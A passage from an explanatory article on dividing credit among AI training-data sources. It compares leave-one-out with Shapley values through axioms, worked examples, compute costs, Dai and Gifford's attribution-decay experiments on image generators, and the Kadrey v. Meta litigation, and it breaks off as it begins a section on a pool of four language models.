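# Shapley values for crediting AI training data sources: where leave-one-out fails and how sampling scales to thousands of sources

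## Training data sources and the problem of dividing credit among them

Training data attribution is the study of how much each part of an AI model's training data contributed to what the model can do. Developers train models on text, code and images from sources such as websites, publishers' archives, code repositories and licensed collections. The owners of that material, and the developers who pay for some of it, have an interest in knowing how much each collection contributed. Different methods of calculating this can give different answers for the same data. The simplest, leave-one-out, removes one collection and measures how much worse the model gets. The main alternative is the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages a collection's effect over every possible combination of the others.

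### How a model learns from a mixture

A language model learns by predicting text. The developer splits the training text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token. The loss measures how bad those predictions are. For each token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so it is near zero when that probability is close to 1 and large when it is close to 0. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps, each intended to lower the loss on a batch of examples. The developer also measures the loss on a test set, which is text kept out of training, to check that the model has learned something general.

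All the sources act on the same parameters. Nobody can open a finished model and find the part that came from a particular newspaper.

Developers describe their training mixtures only in outline. Anthropic trained its model Claude Opus 5 on more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026). The sources were public collections such as Common Crawl (a repository of web pages), licensed and other private datasets, the company's own web crawler, data from users who allowed it, the output of other AI models, and physical texts. The summary does not name any licensor or give an amount for any of these categories. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model has a short paragraph on a "proprietary mix" of the same general kind. Therefore, only the developer can retrain such a model with one source left out and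 compare the results.

### Why credit sources and not only documents

A source is a body of training data credited as one unit, such as a publisher's archive, a website or a code repository. Much of the research on attribution deals with single data points, such as a labelled photograph or a patient's record. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the special case in which every owner holds one data point.

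Whole sources matter because people own, license and sue over them. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) cite the New York Times' lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI as an example in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, and warn that creators who are not fairly compensated may stop producing new, high-quality work. Whole sources also matter for measurement, because the effect of a single article may be far too small to measure when the effect of an entire archive is not. Kwon and Zou point out in *Beta Shapley* (2021) that one more data point barely changes performance once the training set is large. Someone still has to decide where one source ends and the next begins before any credit can be calculated.

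In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) made an early estimate of Shapley values for whole sources rather than single records. They used patient data from UK Biobank, a large British health database, and treated each of the 22 health centres that collected the data as a source. They then estimated each centre's Shapley value for a model that predicts future cancer diagnoses. For colon cancer, the Nottingham centre had a noticeably negative value, meaning that on average its data made the predictions worse. Ghorbani and Zou suspected that the centre had an unusual mix of patients. Age was the strongest predictor of colon cancer across the whole dataset, but in Nottingham the ages of healthy and diagnosed patients did not differ significantly.

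### Coalitions, utility and marginal contributions

Let N be the full set of sources and n the number of sources. A coalition S is any subset of N. Its utility, v(S), is the score of the model the developer would have got by training on those sources alone, for example the amount by which training on S reduces the loss on a test set. By this measure, the empty coalition (no data) scores zero. In game theory, the sources would be players, and v(S) would be what the players in S can earn together.

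Ghorbani and Zou stress that data has no universal value, because its value depends on the learning algorithm, the performance metric and the rest of the training data. A code repository might be worth a lot on a programming test and nothing on a test of medical knowledge. Scores also vary slightly between training runs on identical data, because the parameters start at random values and the examples arrive in a random order. Because of this variation, called seed noise, v(S) is best read as an average over many runs, even when the developer can afford only one.

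The marginal contribution of source i to a coalition S that lacks it is the change in utility when i joins:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

Leave-one-out and the Shapley value both consist of marginal contributions. They differ in which coalitions they use. The leave-one-out value takes a single one, the coalition of all the other sources:

leave-one-out value of i = v(N) − v(N without i)

The Shapley value uses every coalition. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, suggest imagining that the data arrives one contributor at a time, in random order, and that each contributor gets credit for whatever it adds to the data already collected. The average of that credit over all possible orders is the Shapley value. With n sources there are n! orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), so

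φᵢ = (1 / n!) × the sum, over all orders, of [ v(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ) ]

where φᵢ is the Shapley value of source i and Pᵢ is the set of sources that come before i in the order. Many orders put the same set of sources ahead of i, and grouping them together turns the average into a weighted sum over coalitions:

φᵢ = the sum, over all coalitions S without i, of [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ] / [ n × C(n−1, |S|) ]

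Here |S| is the number of sources in S, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size that the other n − 1 sources can form. In a random order, source i is equally likely to land in any of the n positions, which gives the factor 1/n. Once its position is fixed, every coalition of the right size is equally likely to precede it. So each coalition size gets the same total weight, split equally among the coalitions of that size.

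### An example with two sources

Suppose a model trained on source A alone scores 50 points, one trained on source B alone scores 30, and one trained on both scores 70. Removing A from the pair lowers the score by 70 − 30 = 40 points, and removing B lowers it by 70 − 50 = 20. These leave-one-out values add up to 60, so 10 of the model's 70 points are credited to neither source.

For the Shapley value there are two orders to consider.

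| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, then B | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| B, then A | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 45 | 25 | 70 |

The missing 10 points come from overlap. The sources score 50 and 30 separately, a total of 80, but only 70 together, presumably because some of what A teaches is also in B (game theorists would call them substitutes). Leave-one-out deducts the full 10-point overlap from each source, while the Shapley value deducts half of it from each.

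### The four axioms

The usual argument for the Shapley value rests on four conditions, or axioms, for a fair division.

- Efficiency: the values of all the sources add up to the utility of the full training set, with nothing left over.
- Symmetry: if two sources make the same marginal contribution to every coalition that contains neither of them, they get the same value.
- Null player: a source that never changes the utility of any coalition gets zero.
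- Linearity: if the utility is a sum of separate scores, a source's value is the sum of its values for each score, and doubling the score doubles the value.

Linearity is the least intuitive of these, but it is useful. Loss on a test set is normally a sum over test documents, so, as Ghorbani and Zou explain, a source's value for the whole test set should equal the sum of its values for the individual documents. A developer can calculate a source's value on legal questions and on programming questions separately, then add the two.

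Lloyd Shapley proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all the axioms for every possible utility function, so any rule that gives different numbers for the same v(S) violates at least one of them. Rescaled leave-one-out, for example, violates linearity. Multiplying the values 40 and 20 by 70/60 gives about 46.7 and 23.3, which add up to 70, so efficiency holds. But the multiplier depends on the test, so shares calculated separately for two tests will not, in general, add up to the shares for both tests together.

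Without rescaling, leave-one-out breaks only the efficiency axiom. Ghorbani and Zou required symmetry, the null-player condition and additivity (the adding-up half of linearity), but not efficiency, and wrote that leave-one-out does not meet these requirements, although it meets all three. Kwon and Zou later used the term semivalue for any rule that satisfies symmetry, null player and linearity, and showed that every semivalue is a weighted average of marginal contributions. The Shapley value gives every coalition size equal weight, while leave-one-out, also a semivalue, puts all the weight on the largest size. The Shapley value is the only semivalue that satisfies efficiency.

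The importance of the uniqueness result therefore depends heavily on whether the values need to add up to the total. Kwon and Zou think they usually don't in machine learning, because a ranking is enough to find bad data, and multiplying every value by the same positive constant changes the total but not the ranking. Someone dividing a fixed sum of money among publishers, however, needs the shares to add up to that sum. The case for the Shapley value depends less on linearity. Young's *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* derives the same formula using a monotonicity condition instead (roughly, that a player whose marginal contributions rise should not receive less). None of these proofs addresses whether v(S) measures the right thing.

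### From market games to training data

Shapley published the value in 1953, according to *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008), which also describes its applications to economic and political models. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) defined it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". One of his examples is a landlord who owns a cornfield and a group of peasants who own only their labour. He compared his division of the crop with the outcome under pure competition, where each peasant earns a wage equal to the output of one more worker when everyone is already at work. That wage is a leave-one-out value, and Shapley noted that it can be higher or lower than the share he calculated, depending on how output grows with the number of workers.

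Before 2019, according to Jia and colleagues, researchers had applied the Shapley value to data only in stylised cases, with utility functions simple enough for an exact formula. Jia's group wanted to use it in a market they were building with a large US hospital. Patients would contribute parts of their medical records, analysts would pay to train models on them, and the payment would have to go back to the patients. Ghorbani and Zou also published their version, Data Shapley, in 2019. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) names these two groups as the pioneers and describes Data Shapley as increasingly a standard tool for judging data quality, particularly in healthcare.

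### The number of training runs

Each utility in these formulas is the score of a model that must be trained. Leave-one-out needs n + 1 training runs, one on all the sources and one without each source. The exact Shapley value needs the utility of all 2ⁿ coalitions of n sources, though the empty coalition requires no training. For two sources, leave-one-out takes 3 runs and the Shapley value needs 4 utilities. For the 22 British health centres, the counts are 23 and 4,194,304. For a thousand sources, leave-one-out takes 1,001 runs, and the number of coalitions has 302 digits.

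Nobody computes exact Shapley values for thousands of sources, so practical methods estimate them from a sample of coalitions or orders. Even 1,001 runs are infeasible if each one requires training a frontier model from scratch.

### Four positions

Researchers have taken four main approaches to this problem. They disagree as much about what counts as a contribution as about how much computation it takes to measure one.

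The oldest approach is to remove one source and see what changes. *TICDA* (2026), a paper on attribution for models of tabular data, traces it to Cook's distance, a 1977 statistic that measures how far a linear regression moves when one data point is deleted. The approach is attractive because it answers a simple question about cause and effect. Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT apply this test strictly to image generators. In *When AI art has no author* (2026), MIT's news account of their study, Dai argues that it makes little sense to attribute an output to a piece of data if removing that piece leaves the output unchanged.

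Ghorbani and Zou, like Jia and colleagues, argue that a source's credit should be averaged over coalitions, which are subsets of the other sources. They regard removing one source from the full training set as only one comparison among many, and hold that a fair share has to reflect what the source adds to small coalitions as well as large ones.

Wang and colleagues call values that come from training models on many coalitions "retraining-based". They object to the computation these values require, and also to the fact that they describe what a learning procedure does on average, while a company or a court may care about one particular model. Their alternative, In-Run Data Shapley, follows a single training run and uses gradients (the directions in which each example pushes the parameters) to estimate how much each example lowered the test loss at each step. Because Shapley values are linear,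 they can add up the values from each step to get a total for the run.

Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, argue that the utility function involves so many modelling choices that small, reasonable changes to it can shift the values substantially. They also argue that people can exploit this with little effort to move value from some data points to others. Their criticism applies to all semivalues, including leave-one-out and the Shapley value.

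## The case for removing one source at a time

Most decisions about training data concern one source at a time. A licence comes up for renewal, a website asks a developer to stop using its pages, or a publisher offers its archive for a fee. The developer will keep the rest of its data either way. Defenders of leave-one-out argue that the only comparison that matters here is between a model trained with the source and one trained without it.

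### Keeping or dropping a source

Suppose the developer can put a price on utility, and let cᵢ be the cost of keeping source i, including the licence fee and any legal risk. Keeping the source pays when its leave-one-out value is higher than its cost:

v(N) − v(N without i) > cᵢ

A developer who uses Shapley values to decide whether to pay for a source can make the wrong choice. In the earlier example with two sources, B alone scored 30 points and the pair scored 70. A's leave-one-out value was 40, and its Shapley value was 45. If each point is worth a dollar and A's owner asks for $42, a developer who went by the Shapley value would accept. That would leave $70 − $42 = $28, less than the $30 that B brings in without A. The Shapley value is higher because it averages the 40 points A adds to B with the 50 points A would add to an empty training set, a case that doesn't apply to a developer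 who already has B.

The rule works for only one decision at a time. Dropping a source changes the values of the others, so a developer considering several removals has to measure the remaining sources again after each one.

Meta seems to have reasoned in roughly this way about books. In Kadrey v. Meta, thirteen authors brought a copyright case over the training of the company's Llama language models. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), Meta downloaded LibGen, an online library of pirated books, in October 2022 to find out whether training on it was worthwhile. If it was, Meta planned to license those books or similar ones, but in spring 2023 it decided to train on the pirated copies instead.

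*Plaintiffs' Summary Judgment Reply and Opposition to Meta Summary Judgment* (2025) quotes a June 2024 strategy document that describes a "gap approach". Meta would license only books missing from the collections it had already downloaded, and would go first to the publishers with the most missing titles. This is in effect a leave-one-out comparison, and its result depends heavily on what the developer already has. A publisher's catalogue was worth little to Meta partly because Meta had pirated copies of it.

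### The price in a competitive market

Economists have a similar reason for valuing an input by what its last unit adds. Shapley's peasants earned a competitive wage set this way, because employers keep hiring until one more worker would add no more than the wage. The same argument for data is that no developer will pay more for a source than the value the model would lose without it. If a hundred news sites carry much the same stories, a developer can do without any one of them, so each can charge very little. Tap water is cheap for the same reason, since most people can manage with a litre less even though they need water to live.

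On this view, leave-one-out values need not add up to the utility of the whole model. Under constant returns to scale, where doubling every input doubles the output, paying each input its marginal product distributes exactly the total output, by Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions. Under diminishing returns, the payments come to less than the total, as in the two-source example, where the leave-one-out values fell 10 points short. An economist might say that the developer and its customers keep the difference, just as buyers of water keep most of its benefit.

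The argument assumes that the owners sell separately. If the hundred news sites negotiate as a group, the developer has to compare having all of them with having none, and would pay at most the value of the whole group.

### Comparing two models that could exist

Leave-one-out also has a clear meaning as a counterfactual, because it compares two models that a developer could train. *GUDA*, a 2026 paper on image generators, describes retraining without each group of examples as a direct way to find out what the group contributed, but one that usually takes too much computation. Its own method estimates the effect by briefly training the finished model further, a technique known as unlearning.

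Many of the coalitions used to compute a Shapley value have no such practical meaning. With 1,000 sources, a tenth of the weight in each Shapley value falls on coalitions of fewer than 100, and a developer who has 1,000 sources is not going to build a model from so few.

A common alternative for images is to look for the training image that most resembles the output. Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, found that this can be badly misleading. In a generator of handwritten digits trained on 8,192 images, they removed training images very close to some of the outputs and saw no perceptible change in those outputs. In their later study, the share of resemblance-based attributions that were false rose towards 100% as training sets grew, according to image-licensing veteran Paul Melcher, writing in Kaptur.

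A counterfactual must still specify what, if anything, replaces the removed source. A developer could train on less text, repeat some of what remains, or buy something similar, and these choices can give different results. When Dai and Gifford retrained models to check their method, they replaced the removed image with a plain black one. They also kept the starting parameters and the order of the other examples the same, so that random variation between runs would not hide the effect.

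Developers cannot always control the noise so tightly, which weakens the claim that leave-one-out takes little compute. It needs n + 1 runs for n sources only if one run per training set is enough. Suppose that removing a source changes the score by a tenth of the standard deviation between runs on identical data. Averaging 200 runs with the source and 200 without it would give a standard error as large as the effect. The Shapley value has the same problem with noise and needs far more coalitions, so leave-one-out still takes less compute, but for small sources it can need many more than n + 1 runs.

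### A generator with parts that switch off

Dai and Gifford found a way to remove a source exactly without retraining. They work with diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image in steps. Instead of one large model, they train an ensemble of smaller models, each on a different part of the data, and average their predictions at every step. To remove a source, they switch off every model trained on it and generate the image again from the same starting noise.

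Dai and Gifford's 2024 paper trains an ensemble and gives each source a different set of components, with the same number in each set. Switching off one source's set therefore removes that source but leaves every other source in at least one remaining component. With four components, for example, six sources can each have a different pair. Switching off components 1 and 2 removes the source assigned to that pair, and each of the other five sources is still in component 3, component 4 or both. Thirteen components are enough for 1,000 sources, which would take 1,001 full training runs with ordinary leave-one-out, and 22 components are enough for about 705,000 sources. This saves computation only in training, because every component has to run each time the ensemble generates an image. The removals are also exact only for the ensemble, and a single model trained on the same data might respond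 differently.

### Attribution decay

The larger study appeared in *Nature Communications* in August 2026. Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and more than 160,000 images from seven public collections, according to MIT. For comparison, they trained 24 conventional diffusion models on the same data. The two kinds of model generated about equally good images by standard measures, although the ensembles did poorly when trained on little data.

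For each generated image, Dai and Gifford calculated what they call the counterfactual radius. If y is the original image and y₋ᵢ is the image that results after the removal of source i, then

counterfactual radius of y = the largest distance between y and y₋ᵢ, over all sources i

A large radius means that removing at least one source visibly changed the image, while a radius close to zero means that the image would have come out nearly the same whichever source was missing. The radius shrank as training sets grew, following an inverse power law, so each tenfold increase in the number of images divided the radius by roughly the same factor. Dai and Gifford call this attribution decay. They found it whether they compared images by their pixels or by their meaning.

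The radius measures a change in one output, not in the model's score. If removing a source produces a very different picture of equal quality, the radius is large and the leave-one-out value, measured by quality, is zero. But if removing a source changes none of the outputs, it cannot change any score calculated from them.

The study is interesting largely because it removes whole artists and people, which are closer to the sources that owners license. According to Kaptur, the researchers removed every image of one person at a time in six of the ensembles and every work by one artist at a time in two. In an ensemble trained on 1,336 artworks, one generated picture most resembled a painting from the 1400s, probably by either Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Removing all of Campin's work changed the picture substantially. In an ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks, removing everything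 by Thomas Jones left a generated picture essentially unchanged. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) shows one image from a model trained on the work of 744 artists, next to the versions produced by leaving out each artist in turn.

These are still small sources. The two art collections that Dai and Gifford used in 2024, with the same numbers of artworks, had 744 and 2,108 artists, so an average artist supplied about 0.13% of the smaller collection and 0.05% of the larger one. These collections may not be a good guide for a developer with one supplier that provides 5% of its data.

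Dai and Gifford tested several other explanations for the decay. Switching off a source's components can remove about half of the ensemble, which might alter the picture whatever the source contained. The components might also become more alike as their training sets grow, so losing some matters less. Either effect could distort the radius. To check, they trained 1,282 diffusion models from scratch on small sets of handwritten digits and found the same decay without switching off any components. This check is important, but it covers only small training sets.

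They also considered whether the decay occurred because one image is a smaller share of a larger collection. Removing one image out of 256 takes away about 0.4% of the data, but removing one out of 160,000 takes away less than 0.001%. According to MIT, the decay persisted when they held the removed fraction constant. It also persisted in models that respond to text prompts, in models that generate a requested class of image, and under four measures of similarity.

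The evidence is strong for image generators of this size. The largest training set had 162,770 images, while Kaptur estimates that commercial image generators train on around a billion, about 6,000 times as many. Kaptur adds that Dai and Gifford acknowledge they are extrapolating, and that commercial models still produce near-copies of training images about once in a million outputs; those outputs presumably do have an identifiable source. As MIT notes, it is an open question whether attribution decay also occurs in large language models.

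### From "no single source" to "no source"

In the MIT account, Dai extends the point that a piece of data had no effect if removing it changes nothing. If this holds for every piece in turn, Dai says, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any one of them. Gifford goes further, describing outputs that are not "attributable to anything on the internet" and asking how authors could be compensated for them.

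The experiments don't support that last step. They show that no single removal matters, but the sources could still matter together. If several sources supply the same thing, an output can stay the same when any one of them is removed and still depend on having some of them.

Dai and Gifford's own explanation of the decay makes this more likely. According to Kaptur, they conjecture that a large training set contains the same useful features many times, so removing one unit leaves plenty of other examples. If this is right, deleting duplicates would make outputs easier to attribute, a small radius is a sign of redundancy, and the obvious next experiment is to remove several sources at once. Dai and Gifford listed the absence of such removals as a limitation in 2024. They also drew a different conclusion, that unattributable images undermine leave-one-out analysis itself for models trained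 on large datasets and that researchers need an alternative.

### Individual books in Kadrey v. Meta

Meta's lawyers made a similar argument about text in the company's *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025). Citing a declaration by Meta's expert witness, Ungar, they argued that any individual book makes an "infinitesimally small and negligible contribution to model performance". Vanity Fair reported that a single book changed performance on standard benchmarks by less than 0.06%, which Meta considered no different from noise.

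The figure is plausible, but it covers one book at a time and depends on the choice of benchmarks. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that books are especially valuable for teaching a model to handle long passages of text, because they are long and consistent. A benchmark of short questions could easily miss that benefit. If the change is indistinguishable from seed noise, the experiment limits how large the book's effect could be but doesn't show that it is zero.

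Meta argued from this small effect that no market in licences for the authors' books could form, because the books had "insignificant and indeterminable economic value as training data". Authors usually hold the necessary rights themselves, so a developer would have to negotiate hundreds of thousands of separate licences, if not millions, at a cost out of proportion to each book's value. Meta accepted that a single agreement with a large news publisher or Reddit can cover a useful amount, since the publisher owns decades of text and Reddit has a great deal of varied conversation. By this reasoning, a page of text could be worth paying for as part of an archive but worth nothing by itself.

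The plaintiffs replied with evidence about books in bulk. According to *Plaintiffs' Summary Judgment Reply and Opposition to Meta Summary Judgment*, the strategy document from June 2024 set a target of licensing about 10–20% of Llama 4's text and said that acquiring more books would depend heavily on licences. Meta answered that it wanted licences only for relatively small amounts of data it could not get in other ways, and that no reasonable budget would buy the tens of trillions of tokens an advanced model needs.

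Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in June 2025 on fair use, the legal doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's permission. Meta won because the authors had presented no meaningful evidence that Llama's output would damage the market for their books. The small effect of a single book was not the reason, and the order does not mention the 0.06% figure. Chhabria also held that a lost licence fee did not count as harm, whether or not a market for training licences existed, because otherwise the copyright owner would win on that point in every case.

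When Judge Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California discussed the value of training data, he considered it in large amounts. He cited Ungar's declaration, which Meta also relied on, for the point that language models work better with more high-quality text. He also expected a model trained only on public-domain books to lag significantly behind one also trained on copyrighted books. He reasoned that even if one book is worth too little to justify a negotiation, developers would presumably still want to license large numbers of books at once.

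## The case for the Shapley value: substitutes, complements and what leave-one-out misses

If each book adds almost nothing to a model but the whole library adds a lot, the books' leave-one-out values cannot add up to the library's value. Supporters of the Shapley value regard this as the main failing of leave-one-out. It happens whenever sources overlap, and the opposite error happens when sources depend on each other, as an example with just three sources can show.

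### Two near-duplicates and a third source

Suppose A and B are news archives that carry nearly the same articles, and C is a collection of scientific papers. A model scores 40 points when trained on A, on B, or on both, and 20 when trained on C alone. Training on C and either archive gives 70, which is 10 more than the sum of their separate scores, so C and the archives are complements. Training on all three sources also gives 70.

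Removing A or B alone from the full set doesn't lower the model's score, because the other is still there. Removing C lowers it by 70 − 40 = 30 points. The leave-one-out values are therefore 0, 0 and 30, and 40 of the model's 70 points are not credited to any source.

For the Shapley value there are six orders of arrival to consider.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
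| A, B, C | 40 | 0 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 40 | 0 | 30 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 40 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 40 | 30 |
| C, A, B | 0 + 50 = 50 | 0 | 20 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 50 | 20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 21.7 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

A adds 40 or 50 points when it comes before B in the ordering, and nothing when it comes after. The same is true of B relative to A, so the two archives split the credit for the news.

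Removing both archives would lower the score by 70 − 20 = 50 points, even though removing either one alone has no effect. Both zeros correctly measure the effect of a single removal, but they are poor measures of credit because each archive's zero depends on the other archive being present. Dai and Gifford suspected the same kind of redundancy in their large image collections.

Rescaling doesn't help here. Multiplying 0, 0 and 30 by 70/30 makes the values add up to 70, but it gives all 70 points to C, which scores only 20 by itself.

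### Two sources that need each other

Now suppose A is a set of photographs and B is a file of captions for them. The test is to describe new pictures, and neither source helps without the other, so v(A) = v(B) = 0 and v(AB) = 100.

If a model scores 100 points with two sources together and zero with only one or neither, removing either source lowers the score by 100. Leave-one-out therefore credits each source with 100 points, for a total of twice the model's score. The Shapley value averages the points each source adds over the two orders in which they can be added. A source adds nothing when it comes first and 100 points when it comes second, so each gets 50.

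Double-counting of this kind can lead a developer to overpay. Say that a point is worth a dollar and that each owner asks $60 to renew its licence. Dropping either the photographs or the captions alone would save $60 and lose $100, so a developer following the leave-one-out rule renews both and pays $120 for a model worth $100. Measuring the remaining sources again after each removal solves the problem for the two news archives, but it doesn't help here because the developer never makes the first removal.

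The Shapley values of 50 would have led to the right decision at those prices, but only by luck. If the owners asked for $20 and $70, the pair would be worth buying at $90, even though the caption file, at $70, would cost more than its Shapley value of 50. When sources depend on each other this heavily, the developer has to price them as a bundle.

### Interaction terms

Both errors follow from one formula. The idea is to split the utility into pieces, each belonging to a particular group of sources. The interaction term of a group T, written m(T), is the part of the utility that appears only when every member of T is present. Game theorists call it the Harsanyi dividend, and *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) gives the usual recursive definition:

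m(T) = v(T) − the sum of m(R), over all smaller non-empty groups R contained in T

For a single source, m is just the score of that source alone. For a pair, it is the difference between the joint score and the two separate scores:

m(AB) = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B)

This is negative for substitutes and positive for complements. The utility of any coalition S is then the sum of the terms for all the groups inside it:

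v(S) = the sum of m(T), over all non-empty groups T contained in S

A utility function can be split like this in only one way, as *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026) explains. Each piece can be treated as a small game, worth m(T) to any coalition that contains all of T and nothing to any other.

Removing source i from the full set destroys every piece whose group includes i and leaves the rest alone. Therefore,

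leave-one-out value of i = the sum of m(T), over all groups T containing i

The Shapley value is linear, so it can be worked out for each piece separately and then added up. If the sources arrive in random order, the amount m(T) appears when the last member of T arrives. Every member of T is equally likely to be last, so each gets an equal share on average:

φᵢ = the sum of m(T) / |T|, over all groups T containing i

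In other words, leave-one-out gives every member of a group the whole of the interaction term, and the Shapley value divides it among them. The difference between the two measures is

leave-one-out value of i − φᵢ = the sum of m(T) × (1 − 1/|T|), over all groups T containing i

Single-source groups add nothing to the difference between the leave-one-out value and the Shapley value, because 1 − 1/1 = 0. If there are no interactions, both values equal the source's score on its own. A negative term for a pair lowers the leave-one-out value below the Shapley value, so leave-one-out undercounts substitutes. It overcounts complements because their term is positive, which raises the leave-one-out value above the Shapley value.

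The formulas give the right answers for the two archives and the scientific papers:

| Group T | m(T) | A, leave-one-out | A, Shapley | C, leave-one-out | C, Shapley |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40 | 40 | 40 | | |
| B | 40 | | | | |
| C | 20 | | | 20 | 20 |
| AB | −40 | −40 | −20 | | |
| AC | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| BC | 10 | | | 10 | 5 |
| ABC | −10 | −10 | −3.3 | −10 | −3.3 |
| Total | 70 | 0 | 21.7 | 30 | 26.7 |

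B's values are the same as A's. The term for all three sources is −10 because the pairs AC and BC each include a 10-point bonus for combining news with science, and the full model gets that bonus only once.

The signs are harder to interpret for groups of three or more. Three identical sources that score 40 points alone or in any combination have a term of −40 for every pair and +40 for the trio, even though they are not complements. A safer general rule is to compare marginal contributions directly. If a source never adds more to a larger coalition than to a smaller one inside it, its leave-one-out value is its smallest marginal contribution and cannot exceed the average of them all, which is the Shapley value. If it never adds less to the larger coalition, its leave-one-out value is its largest marginal contribution and cannot fall below the Shapley value.

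A game is convex if a player's contribution never shrinks as the group it joins grows. According to *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025), the Shapley value of a convex game lies in the core, meaning that every group of players receives at least what it could earn alone. If all the sources are complements in this sense, no group of owners could do better by leaving and training a model on its own data.

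Most collections of data presumably contain both substitutes and complements. *Cooperative networks and Hodge-Shapley value* (2022) gives a textbook example in which one player has a left-hand glove and two players have a right-hand glove each. A pair is worth 1 and a single glove is worth nothing. The Shapley value is 2/3 for the left glove and 1/6 for each right glove, while the leave-one-out values are 1 for the left glove and 0 for each right glove. The leave-one-out values add up to the right total because double-counting complements happens to cancel undercounting substitutes, but they differ from the Shapley values for every player.

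The Shapley value does not obviously give the better answer here. The two right-glove owners would compete to sell, pushing the price of a right glove towards zero, which is its leave-one-out value. The left-glove owner could also object that she and one of the others can make a pair worth 1 without the third player, yet their Shapley values total only 5/6. The argument for paying each right-glove owner 1/6 is that a pair needs a right glove, and nothing distinguishes the one in use from the spare.

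### A thousand equal sources

Sources can be substitutes without being near-duplicates. If more data of any kind brings diminishing returns, each source makes the others a little less useful. Take 1,000 sources of equal size and quality, and let a coalition of k of them have the utility

v = 1 − (k + 1)^(−0.5)

A model trained on one source scores 0.29, on ten sources 0.70, on a hundred 0.90 and on all thousand 0.968. The thousandth source raises the score by about 0.0000158, which is the leave-one-out value of every source. The thousand leave-one-out values total 0.0158, or about 1.6% of the model's score. The Shapley values must be equal and add up to 0.968, so each is about 0.000968, roughly 61 times the leave-one-out value.

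The factor of 61 depends on the curve, so the size of the gap between the Shapley and leave-one-out values is much less certain than its direction. With an exponent of −0.1, the score is still only 0.50 with all thousand sources, and the Shapley value is about 10 times the leave-one-out value. Tamine and colleagues study a model in which the score depends on the mix of data and not on the amount. A new source then matters only because it shifts the mix, and the shift in a coalition of k sources is roughly proportional to 1/k. They prove that as the number of sources n grows, a typical source's Shapley value shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, while the last source's contribution shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Going by the leading terms alone, the Shapley value would be about 7.5 times the leave-one-out value with 1,000 sources, but the remaining terms could change that figure noticeably.

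The extra credit comes from small coalitions. In the square-root example, a source gets just over half of its Shapley value from the orders in which it is among the first three of the thousand sources to arrive. A reader who doubts that a model trained on three sources is relevant to one trained on a thousand will not find the Shapley value more accurate than the smaller leave-one-out score.

When all the sources are equal, the leave-one-out values have only the wrong total, and rescaling them gives exactly the Shapley values. But noise makes small values harder to use. In *Helpful or Harmful Data?*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied how often a score has the wrong sign when the other training examples are drawn afresh from the same task, so that an example that helps on average can look harmful. For each measure, they derived an upper limit on the probability of a wrong sign, equal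 to the variance of the marginal contributions divided by the square of their average. The limit is lower for the Shapley value if an example's influence declines as the training set grows and marginal contributions vary most in the largest sets. In their experiments with BERT, a small language model, the Shapley value also kept its sign more consistently than leave-one-out. They estimated the Shapley value with a mathematical approximation of fine-tuning because training a model for every subset would have taken too long.

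### Clusters of data points

Several groups demonstrated the problem with redundancy in 2026, using data small enough to check. In *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization*, Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber (2026) trained a small neural network to separate two classes using eight points, in clusters of three, two, two and one. Deleting any whole cluster changed the network's decision boundary substantially and caused errors in that region. Deleting a single point changed the boundary only if that point had no neighbours, so the isolated point was the only one with a leave-one-out value above zero.

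When points are added in random order, a point adds value only if it is the first of its cluster to arrive. Each point in a cluster of n has a 1/n chance of being first, so its Shapley value is 1/n of what the cluster is worth. If all four clusters are worth the same, the lone point gets a full share, each point in a pair gets half a share, and each point in the largest cluster gets a third. These Shapley values add up to the total, while leave-one-out credits only a quarter of it.

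In *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, Bai and Zhi (2026) model data as groups of interchangeable points, where one point is enough to cover its group. They prove that if every group has at least two points, every leave-one-out value is zero, however much the groups are worth, because removing any one point leaves its group covered.

Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026) show the same effect in *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* by duplicating a dataset. Their classifier labels a test point by a vote among the five nearest training points. In the original data, only three training points had nonzero leave-one-out values. After they added one copy of every point, all the leave-one-out values were zero, but most of the nonzero Shapley values remained nonzero.

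These cases are deliberately simple. In the clustered examples, a second point from the same cluster adds nothing, whereas a second news archive usually adds something. These cases show that leave-one-out can fail, even completely, but not how common the failure is among the sources developers use.

### A pool of four language models

Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026) compared the two measures in a more realistic setting in *Compositional RL*, although the players were language models, not sources of training data. They measured how much each model contributes to a system in which several models answer questions together, for example by debating or merging their answers. For most of the study, they used leave-one-out to save computation.

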